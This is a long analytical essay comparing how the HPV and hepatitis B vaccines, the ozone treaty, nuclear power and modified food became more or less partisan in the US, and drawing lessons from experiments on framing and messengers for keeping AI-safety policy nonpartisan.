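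But campaigners did choose some of their messengers. They could have spent more of the 1990s recruiting Republicans who would stay committed when the politics became difficult, and relied less on Gore after 2006. They also had some choice over how closely they tied the science to one remedy. People who heard about several policies, including some that conservatives liked, might have had less reason to dispute the temperature data. The evidence for each of these steps is suggestive, and the emissions-trading bill shows how little the choice of policy can achieve once the parties are fighting.

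AI, like climate change, involves a concentrated industry with much to lose from regulation. But the AI industry is less united, and its money is on both sides of the fight over regulation. Fossil-fuel companies eventually divided over climate science too, but mostly after Kyoto, when the organised opposition was already well established.

The remedies for AI risk also require regulation, which solution aversion would lead conservatives to resist. So far the polls show little sign of this resistance, since most Republicans want more regulation of AI. An international treaty could meet more opposition. McCright and Dunlap describe how conservatives saw a binding climate treaty as a threat to national sovereignty and economic growth, and most Republicans already prefer to regulate AI without other countries. A campaigner who warns about AI while proposing a treaty could therefore put off Republicans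 who would have accepted the same warning alongside a domestic testing law.

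## Vaccines, ozone, nuclear power and modified crops compared

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, and there is a vaccine against each. American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren in the 1990s with little argument. When legislators proposed the same for the HPV vaccine in 2006, they started a national dispute. Climate change has no similar issue to compare it with, so the two vaccines are about the closest thing to a natural experiment on how a technical question becomes political.

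### Two vaccines, two launches

In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, and later for older children who had missed it. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, the Yale law professor Kahan (2013) describes what followed as uneventful. State health officials added the vaccine to their school requirements through routine guidelines, and parents heard about it from their children's doctors.

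Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fast-track its vaccine Gardasil, the first against HPV. The agency reserves fast-track review for treatments of serious diseases. The serious disease in this case was cervical cancer, so the FDA approved the vaccine in 2006 for women and girls only. The CDC then recommended it for girls of 11 and 12, because the vaccine doesn't help someone who already has the virus. The public therefore first heard of Gardasil as a vaccine for young girls against a sexually transmitted infection, and some newspapers and magazines covered it as a story about promiscuity.

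Merck also paid for a national campaign to make state legislatures require the vaccine. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, recount that the company enlisted Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also donated to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. In 2007 Perry ordered that girls get the vaccine before starting middle school. Reporters uncovered the donations, the Texas legislature overturned the order, and Merck gave up its campaign. The chair of the American Academy of Pediatrics' infectious diseases committee told American Medical News (2007) that Merck was right to stop, because the argument over requirements was distracting from the vaccine's benefits.

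In 2006 and 2007, legislators in 24 states proposed requiring HPV vaccination, but only two of the bills passed, according to *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010). Virginia adopted its requirement after Merck agreed to open a factory there.

Kahan thinks Merck was in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was about to bring out a rival vaccine. Without the fast track, he argues, the FDA would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls about three years later, and insurers and public programmes would have paid for them even without a school requirement. Some girls would have caught the virus during the delay. But the lobbying campaign looks like a worse mistake than the fast track, because Merck could have had early approval without it. Religious groups had said publicly that they wouldn't oppose approval as long as nobody made the vaccine compulsory.

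By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series, while about 90% of children had the hepatitis B vaccine. The gap exaggerates the effect of the dispute, because most states required the hepatitis B vaccine but not the HPV vaccine. HPV vaccine uptake has also risen since then, with about six in ten teenagers up to date by 2023.

### Was the launch to blame?

Kahan's explanation relies on "cultural cognition", the tendency to judge evidence about a risk according to the views of one's social group. He and his colleagues had tested this on the HPV vaccine. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think its risks outweighed its benefits, while people with egalitarian and communal values tended to think the opposite. They then showed participants arguments from fictional experts whose values seemed similar to or different from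 their own. Opinion divided further when each expert took the side expected of someone with their values, but the division disappeared when the experts swapped sides.

Kahan concludes that the groups would have agreed about the vaccine if nobody had given them a reason to see it as a fight between groups. But in the same research, balanced scientific information also drove participants further apart, even with no expert on either side, which counts against his conclusion. Some participants may already have heard about the political row, but the subject itself may have been enough to divide them.

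*School Mandates for HPV Vaccination* (Colgrove, 2010) gives a longer list of causes, drawn from interviews with 71 legislators, officials and others who took part in the state debates. They named eight obstacles. Five concerned the vaccine itself: it was new, it was expensive, the virus spreads through sex, it doesn't spread through casual contact, and people disliked Merck's part in making policy. The other three were dislike of government coercion, anti-vaccination activism and the policymaking process.

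Several of these obstacles applied to hepatitis B too, as Kahan argued on the website of his Cultural Cognition Project. The hepatitis B vaccine was also expensive, at around $100 when new, according to *Global challenges of implementing human papillomavirus vaccines*. But the viruses differ more than he suggests. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so a doctor can recommend the vaccine for a newborn without mentioning sex. With HPV, even some doctors and officials who did not object to the vaccine doubted that schools should require it. A paediatrician quoted in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries* called it "more of an individual issue".

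Merck's campaign and the vaccine's newness are the differences that best fit Kahan's account. The review *Lessons from the failure of human papillomavirus vaccine state requirements* notes that before the vaccine was approved, some observers had expected trouble over cost and conservative opposition, but the uproar over early requirements soon overshadowed those concerns. Rhode Island is a small test of Kahan's account. Its health officials began requiring the vaccine in 2015 through the ordinary administrative process, and the rule survived protests from some parents. Merck's campaign was probably the main reason the dispute grew so large so quickly. A quieter launch might still have caused a dispute, but a smaller one.

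Perry's role also bears on the argument about champions. He was a conservative governor with a strong following among the voters most likely to object, and his support didn't persuade them. However, the donations make his case a poor test of whether a trusted messenger could have. When he ran for president four years later, his Republican rival Michele Bachmann was still attacking him over the order.

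### How political conflict stayed in the news

Reporters did not at first treat the HPV vaccine as a political fight. In *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, Fowler and Gollust (2015) studied news coverage of the vaccine and of a 2009 row over breast cancer screening guidelines. Once stories on either topic began to feature arguments between politicians, later stories kept returning to them. Coverage of the screening guidelines shrank within a week, but the share of articles mentioning political controversy rose to about six in ten (Fowler and Gollust, The Society Pages, 2015). Stories about the HPV vaccine still mentioned the political fight after states had moved to milder measures such as public education.

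Fowler and Gollust linked this coverage to a national survey. In states where the coverage was more political, people were less supportive of HPV requirements and of immunisation programmes in general, and had less confidence in doctors and the government. That could be because politicians fight hardest where the public is already hostile. The survey therefore included an experiment in which some people read about a political conflict over the vaccine. Among those who had probably not heard of the conflict before, reading about it clearly reduced confidence in doctors, but the evidence that it reduced support for immunisation programmes was marginal. Purely medical disagreement did not make people more distrustful.

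Other experiments disagree about whether news coverage of controversy changes opinions on policy. In a 2010 study by Gollust and colleagues, news of the controversy lowered support for HPV requirements but left support for other vaccines unchanged, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Fowler, Nagler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of politicized media coverage*, gave 3,012 Americans news articles about either the HPV vaccine or mask-wearing. Articles that emphasised controversy, scientific uncertainty or party conflict all made people more confused and upset, but none changed their opinions on policy. The experiment took place in the summer of 2020, when most people already had strong views on masks, and one article may not be enough to change a view.

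For AI, this suggests that a quarrel between politicians can outlast the bill that caused it. It is weaker evidence that the quarrel turns voters against the policy.

### The quiet vaccine becomes partisan

For about three decades the hepatitis B vaccine was a good example of how to keep an issue out of politics, but it no longer is. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became Trump's health secretary in 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the expert committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose their replacements (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*, 2026). In December the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending the vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus, according to KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025).

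In March 2026, a federal judge blocked both the change and a wider cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. Trump later signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

In January 2026, 85% of Democrats but only 61% of Republicans told KFF, a health research organisation, that they were confident the hepatitis B vaccine was safe. The parties have also moved apart on childhood vaccines in general. In 2001, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans told Gallup that vaccinating children was extremely important, according to WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026). In October 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats still said so, but only 27% of Republicans did. Even so, about two-thirds of Republicans supported school vaccine requirements in a poll Newsmax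 reported in February.

Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns began to fall before policy changed. About 80% of newborns had the vaccine within a day of birth from 2020 to 2022. The share began to fall in mid-2023 and was 65.6% by June 2026 (HealthDay, *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth*, 2026). Kennedy had criticised the vaccine on Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2023, but researchers who studied the first two years of the decline said they could not identify a single explanation (PhillyVoice, *Newborn vaccination against hepatitis B declined*, 2026). Arguments about vaccines in general had grown more heated since the COVID-19 pandemic.

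Handling the hepatitis B vaccine administratively kept it out of politics, but also left its recommendation exposed, because one cabinet secretary could replace the experts. AI rules left to a technical agency would be exposed in the same way. The recommendation still did a great deal of good during its thirty years without political conflict. Before 1991, about 18,000 American children caught hepatitis B each year before they turned 10, and fewer than 1,000 do now.

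### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of those cans in 1978, but then attention faded and policy stalled.

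In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop almost all production.

The evidence behind the 1987 ozone treaty was less clear at the time than it looks today, although advocates of technical, nonpartisan communication often say that clear evidence made the agreement possible. Scientists had good laboratory evidence that chlorine destroys ozone, but they were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic hole. The research flights that tied it firmly to chlorine were taking place while diplomats were finishing the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later insisted that the hole had not driven the talks.

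DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reliable evidence showed they were dangerous, but it disputed the evidence, and it largely stopped looking for substitutes after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. In September 1986 it began supporting international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, it agreed to stop making CFCs altogether.

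DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. An environmental group had sued to force the US government to regulate CFCs, so limits at home were likely, and an international treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too. DuPont was also well placed to sell the replacements, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

The Reagan administration was divided over the ozone treaty. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Lee Thomas, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wanted a strong one. Officials in the budget office, the White House science office and the Interior Department resisted. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel preferred "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and suncream. Hodel said they had misrepresented him, but the idea became a national joke. Reagan, who had himself had skin cancer, sided with Shultz and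 Thomas, and in 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

### Communication or cheap remedies?

Scientists and journalists could easily explain the ozone problem by describing the layer as a shield with a hole in it and the danger as skin cancer, a disease people already knew. Public concern clearly mattered in the 1970s, when shoppers gave up spray cans before the government required it. Hodel's critics also used ridicule very effectively in 1987.

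But the remedy was unusually cheap. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have far exceeded the costs even if the United States had acted alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares these figures with an estimate that the Kyoto climate treaty would have cost the country about $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. Both sets of estimates are rough, and the Kyoto figure leaves out most of the benefit to other countries. Still, the difference is so large that better wording could hardly have made up for it.

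The CFCs in spray cans had ready substitutes in the 1970s, but in 1987 nobody was selling a good replacement for those in refrigerators. Governments set limits first and relied on companies to find one. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want AI companies to develop better safety methods, although DuPont's chemists already had promising candidates.

Later events suggest that cost and industry support matter more than when politicians vote. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits some of the climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs. The remedy was cheap, and chemical companies and business groups supported the amendment. It won 21 Republican votes at a time when hardly any other climate measure could, but the Senate was no longer unanimous, as 27 Republicans voted against it.

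The original treaty met some partisan opposition after it took effect. In 1995 House Republicans proposed bills to undo the American ban on CFCs, and Arizona passed a law that purported to allow production within the state. By then most companies had switched to substitutes, so few had any reason to support these efforts.

Cheap remedies therefore probably explain more of the political agreement than communication does, though communication helps explain why governments looked for a remedy at all. The two explanations can't be separated completely, because public pressure helped persuade DuPont to pay for research on substitutes.

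### Nuclear power

American leaders of both parties promoted nuclear power in the 1950s, starting with the Republican president Dwight Eisenhower. A protest movement grew in the 1970s, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania strengthened it. Opposition became more common among Democrats, many of whom were close to the environmental movement.

Politicians have since moved closer together on nuclear power. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up reactor licensing. The Biden administration wanted to triple US nuclear capacity by 2050, and Trump has set a higher target. Democrats who worry about climate change have found a reason to support a technology that Republicans already liked for other reasons.

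Nuclear power has depolarised much less among voters than in Congress. Between Pew Research Center's 2020 and 2025 surveys, support for building more nuclear power plants rose from 53% to 69% among Republicans and from 37% to 52% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties went from 16 points to 17. But a small majority of Democrats now agrees with most Republicans, so a Democratic politician can support a new reactor without defying most of the party's voters.

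### Genetically modified food

Many Americans distrust genetically modified food, although large scientific reviews have found it no riskier to eat than other food. In a 2019 Pew survey, 51% said it was worse for people's health. In 2016, Pew found almost no difference between the parties, with 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats holding that view. The party figures are ten years old, and Kennedy, who has long criticised modified crops, has since joined a Republican government, so the parties may now differ more.

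Presidents of both parties supported modified crops, and neither party made opposition to them part of its programme. The main opponents were consumer groups, environmentalists and organic food companies, whose worries about big corporations and unnatural food appeal to some people on both the left and the right. This is consistent with the idea that elite cues divide the public, since party leaders gave none. Most people also rarely hear politicians discuss the subject, so they may never have had to connect it with a party.

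The policy dispute was mostly about labels on modified food. Food companies spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat ballot measures that would have required labels, but Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014. The industry then asked Congress for a single national rule to override Vermont's, and in 2016 Congress passed one with votes from both parties. Critics thought it was weak because companies could put the information behind a code that shoppers had to scan. Public worry about modified food did not differ by party, and it led to a law, though on terms that suited the industry.

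### The five cases side by side

In the table, the remedy is what people worried about the risk asked for. The risk is the disease for the vaccines, and the technology for nuclear power and modified food.

| Case | Main evidence | Cost of the remedy | Organised opponents | First prominent political sponsor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Clinical trials and long use | Low | Few until the 2020s | None; health agencies led | Little sign of one for decades; 24 points on its safety in 2026 |
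| HPV vaccine | Recent clinical trials | Moderate | Religious conservatives and anti-vaccination groups, mainly against requirements | Rick Perry, a Republican, for the requirement | Split along cultural lines, including within the Republican Party |
| Ozone | Chemistry, then measurements of the atmosphere | Low compared with the benefits | CFC makers until 1986 | Reagan's State Department and EPA, for the treaty | None in the Senate vote of 1988 |
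| Nuclear power | Engineering estimates and a few accidents | High if it means closing plants | The nuclear industry, against tighter limits | Eisenhower, for the technology | 17 points on building more plants in 2025 |
| Modified food | Safety studies that found no added risk | Low for labels | Seed and food companies, against labels | Presidents of both parties, for the technology | 1 point on health effects in 2016 |

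The table's five cases are too few to support a general rule, such as that cheap remedies and few opponents together prevent a party gap. Even if each of the four possible causes had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and the table has at most five of them. The causes are also linked. DuPont stopped opposing the treaty partly because the remedy was cheap for it, so we can't tell from the ozone row whether the cheap remedy or the lack of opposition mattered.

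The way people choose cases makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress dealt with 100 technical issues, 20 became partisan, and experts used neutral language on 80% of both the partisan and the nonpartisan issues. Someone who studied only the 80 successes would find neutral language in 64 of them and might well recommend it. But experts also used it on 16 of the 20 failures, so it made no difference. Advocates who cite successes such as ozone and aviation safety are in much the same position unless they also look for failures where people did the same things.

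The result of a comparison can also depend on when it is made. A researcher who compared the vaccines in 2010 would have counted hepatitis B as a success, but might not do so in 2026. American parties were also much less divided in 1987 than they are now, so a method that worked for ozone might fail today.

The two vaccines are better evidence than the other cases because they share so much, and the features they share can't explain why only one of them caused a fight in its first years. But they differ in several ways at once, including the age of the children, the role of the manufacturer and the decade.

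A few cases can, however, disprove a general rule. Hepatitis B shows that a sensitive subject and a school requirement don't always lead to a political fight, though its recent history shows that decades without a fight don't rule out a later one. Perry's order shows that a sponsor from the sceptical side isn't always enough to prevent one. Modified food shows that widespread fear can exist without a party gap. These cases don't show how likely each outcome is for AI.

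Two positive lessons also have support from outside these cases. Experiments on the HPV vaccine and on climate change found that people respond to who takes which side, so launching an issue in a way that ties it to one camp is risky. The lesson about cost fits the ozone case and experiments on solution aversion, in which people more readily accepted that a problem existed when they liked the remedy. On that basis, requiring AI companies to report incidents should be easier to keep nonpartisan than limiting training. DuPont could give up CFCs and keep 98% of its sales, but a company whose main business is building more powerful AI models has no comparable substitute to sell.

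## Can wording and messengers prevent a partisan split?

Careful wording can keep a campaigner from accidentally starting a partisan fight, but it is much less likely to stop politicians who want one. Most of the relevant experiments took place in the United States and concerned subjects other than AI, such as oil drilling and the Zika virus. Researchers have begun to test messages about AI risk, but few have published results by party.

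### Do arguments still count after a split?

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested how the influence of arguments changes when people learn that the parties disagree. Their two survey experiments covered offshore drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to let some immigrants who had arrived as children stay legally. Participants read a mix of strong and weak arguments for and against the proposal. Some read nothing about the parties, while others learned which party supported the proposal and whether the two parties were far apart or fairly close.

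People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close or weren't mentioned. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if the other side had the better argument. They also became more confident in their opinions, although the arguments had influenced them less.

A larger experiment partly contradicts this. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, gave 4,531 Americans messages on 24 policy issues. Some also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often moved people more than the message did, but the message worked about as well whether or not people were told the leader's view. Suppose a good argument raised Republican support for AI safety tests by 4 points and Trump's opposition lowered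 it by 8. Republicans who heard both would end up 4 points less supportive, compared with 8 points if they heard only Trump's view.

The later experiment covered many more issues, so it is probably the better guide to most issues. But it didn't emphasise how far apart the parties were, and that emphasis weakened arguments in the earlier experiment. Campaigners should keep arguing after a split, but they shouldn't expect arguments to cancel out the influence of a hostile party leader.

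Endorsement by the opposing party can also reduce people's support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement, and support fell when people's own party opposed it or the opposing party supported it. A Democratic champion might therefore reduce Republican support for AI safety even if Republican leaders said nothing. The effect may be weaker for AI, though, because many people already have opinions about it, whereas they had little besides the parties' positions by which to judge an invented trade deal.

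Support from both parties may work best when it is clear that only some politicians in each party share it. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook studied how party loyalty affects people's views of an energy law. Loyalty mattered less when some politicians from each party supported the law, but a consensus between the parties didn't reduce its influence. Perhaps voters have no party line to follow when their party is divided. Someone promoting an AI testing bill could therefore name Thune and Klobuchar as supporters without falsely claiming that everyone in Washington agrees.

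Warning people about polarisation may have side effects. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that news about a deeply divided public moderates people's views on issues but increases their hostility towards the other party. An article about the "partisan war over AI" could therefore make readers more hostile to the other party, even if it moderates their views on AI.

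### Unfamiliar technologies

People can divide over a technology without any cue from a politician. Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed well over 1,000 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials (*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, 2009). Among those given no further information, roughly 60% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, whatever their cultural values. Among those who first read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, more than 80% of people with individualistic and hierarchical values thought so, compared with fewer than 25% of people with egalitarian and communal values.

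Balanced information about nanotechnology moved the groups' views further apart, as it did with the HPV vaccine. Most Americans have now heard a good deal about AI's benefits and dangers, but AI hasn't divided them nearly so sharply, so the nanotechnology result may be a poor forecast for AI.

In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) directly tested the effect of bundling an issue with politicised ones. Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Americans who read neutral information about it didn't divide along cultural lines. Egalitarian participants reacted with more alarm than individualistic ones when the information linked Zika to global warming, and with less when it linked Zika to unlawful immigration.

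This is the best evidence that communicators can create a split by accident, because the disease was the same in every version. However, the researchers wrote the texts to provoke and measured reactions immediately. For AI, the practical advice is to leave out links to other political issues that the argument doesn't need. For example, an article about stolen AI models can explain the theft without discussing immigration, though a politician could still connect the two.

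### Warnings and corrections

Campaigners can also prepare people for an attack. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, ran nationally representative survey experiments on hydraulic fracturing, a way of extracting oil and gas, and carbon nanotubes, a material with uses in solar power. They use "politicisation" more narrowly than usual, to mean playing up scientific uncertainty to cast doubt on a consensus.

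News of a scientific consensus made people more favourable to the technologies, but claims that politics had tainted the science cancelled this effect. Warning people in advance to ignore such claims restored much of the effect. Correcting the claims afterwards also helped, but less reliably. Psychologists call the advance warning "inoculation", because a weak dose of a misleading argument prepares people for the full one.

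AI risk is harder to protect in this way because scientists have no comparable consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. Inoculation suits narrower facts better. A campaigner could tell readers that METR has published its findings on the Hugging Face attack and that some people will still call such incidents a hoax. The campaigner should describe that claim without saying who makes it, because naming Trump would introduce the party cue the warning was meant to guard against.

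### Other people's values

Moral reframing means defending a policy with values the listener holds, even if the speaker would normally give other reasons. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) had participants read one of several environmental messages. Conservatives who read about pollution as contamination, an appeal to purity, expressed environmental attitudes close to those of liberals, while a message about harm to nature left a clear gap between the two groups.

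Their later paper, *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), extends this to other issues. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals supported military spending more after reading that the military helps poor people advance. Few people argue like this without prompting. When the researchers asked liberals to persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, only 9% used a conservative value.

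Campaigners might therefore win Republican support for AI safety by appealing to national strength, arguing that a country shouldn't depend on machines that nobody can control. But opponents of regulation appeal to the same value when they say the United States must beat China. A campaigner who persuades people that national strength matters most may also make them more receptive to that argument.

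The messenger can matter as much as the values. *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) found that corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's usual interest. Such a messenger obviously has something to lose, so listeners have less reason to suspect a party motive. That advantage disappears quickly when people suspect a financial motive instead, as they did with Rick Perry's order on the HPV vaccine.

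### Is one good message enough?

Campaigns often assume that each group needs its own message. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an advert about a policy in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first tested many adverts and used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom. New participants then saw the advert predicted to work best on them, the one that had performed best overall, or one picked at random.

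When all the adverts were about the same policy, targeted adverts moved opinion at least 70% more than the alternatives on average. This advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and targeting by more than one personal characteristic added nothing. If a good general advert moved opinion by 3 points, a 70% improvement would bring that to about 5 points, but on many issues the gain might be close to zero.

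Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI-written arguments against participants' existing views changed people's minds, but that arguments customised to each person's traits and beliefs did little better than a generic one. The two experiments had nearly 3,700 participants, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). The results may differ from those of Tappin and colleagues because they chose adverts using evidence about who had responded to them, whereas a writer who tailors a message from a person's profile is guessing.

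For keeping an issue nonpartisan, the average effect is also the wrong figure to maximise. Consider two invented messages, in an audience with equal numbers from each party:

| | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Average effect | Change in party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | +8 points | −2 points | +3 points | 10 points wider if Democrats were already more supportive |
| Message B | +3 points | +3 points | +3 points | None |

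A campaign that looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer either message. Showing Message A only to Democrats would avoid the Republican loss but still widen the gap by 8 points. Using one tested message that moves both parties is usually safer.

### Messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of AI messages. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits the idea that security arguments reach conservatives.

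This method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them changes minds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, but they didn't test that explanation. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI. The ranking also doesn't show that a campaign about jobs would produce support for laws to prevent catastrophe, since a voter worried about work might prefer retraining grants.

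The incidents of 2026 may also have made catastrophe easier to believe in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the consultancy replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. It reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified.

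Conservatives were apparently unmoved by the executives' knowledge of the systems and by the fact that they were warning against their own products, the two things that had made them seem a natural choice of messenger. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it gives no numbers. It didn't assign participants to the scripts at random either, so the result is more a hypothesis to test than a finding.

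Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. It may therefore be easier to win Republican support for a treaty than polls suggest, if the treaty addresses fears about China.

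*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a randomised experiment within a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Each respondent said whether one position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for a Democratic or Republican candidate who held it. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on blocking state AI laws. But in the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican candidates who supported blocking them lost favour even among Republican-leaning voters.

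So a candidate's party label didn't erase the effect of the policy. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's reports about switching votes cautiously, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published the work, campaigns against efforts to block state laws. Child protection is also about the easiest AI policy to support.

The same survey showed respondents quotations without naming who said them. Respondents agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to develop moral discernment (60%) and least with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%). Because the names were removed, these results measure agreement with the wording alone. The researchers would have needed a second group that saw the pope's name to measure his effect as a messenger.

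Longer discussion can produce bigger changes, at least in a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. People who already knew the subject well moved less. The audience was plainly unusual in starting at 50%, and there was no comparison group.

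### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics say that warnings about existential risk distract the public from harms such as bias and misinformation. If they are right, safety campaigners would have to choose between warning about extinction and keeping the goodwill of people who work on those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI causing catastrophe, others read five about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent.

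The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects are small but fairly reliable. People remained more concerned about immediate harms throughout.

The evidence on distraction is less consistent. In the second experiment, catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment showed no such drop (the estimate was +0.11, indistinguishable from zero). In the first experiment, the same headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

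A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely. But the experiments measured concern in individual readers, so they can't show whether a newspaper with one AI reporter, or a senator with one AI bill, would neglect bias to deal with extinction risk. The article also gives no results by party, so a distraction effect among Democrats alone could have gone unnoticed.

Even this finding caused a small quarrel over wording. Hoes announced it on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the result but calls the phrase "beyond obnoxious".

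### Rewriting a sentence about audits

Here is an invented sentence of the kind a progressive campaign might publish:

> Republicans are letting Big Tech oligarchs unleash dangerous, racist AI, and only bold new regulation with equity audits can stop them.

A neutral version could read:

> Before a company releases one of the most powerful AI models, independent auditors should check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it could escape its developers' control, and whether it treats people differently because of their race.

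| Original words | Change | What it does | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Republicans are letting" | Cut | Removes the party cue | Who is responsible, if Republicans did block the rules |
| "Big Tech oligarchs" | "a company" | Drops language close to Sanders's | Anger at concentrated power |
| "dangerous" | Two named dangers | Gives auditors something they can test | Speed, and some urgency |
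| "racist", "equity audits" | "treats people differently because of their race" | Avoids the dispute over diversity programmes | Terms that civil-rights supporters recognise |
| "bold new regulation" | "auditors should check" | Replaces an attitude to government with a specific duty | A sense of ambition |

Some of these changes are more useful than others. The attack on oligarchs, for example, may no longer be left-wing. Toscano and Stone's survey quoted politicians without naming the speakers, and 44% of voters agreed with a statement by the Republican Josh Hawley that AI was working to "install a rich and powerful elite". A campaigner who automatically removed populist language could lose conservatives as well as progressives.

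Also dropping the clause about race would change the policy being described. If the bill still contained the audits for discrimination, the sentence would mislead people about what they were supporting. A campaign that doesn't want those audits should remove them from the bill itself.

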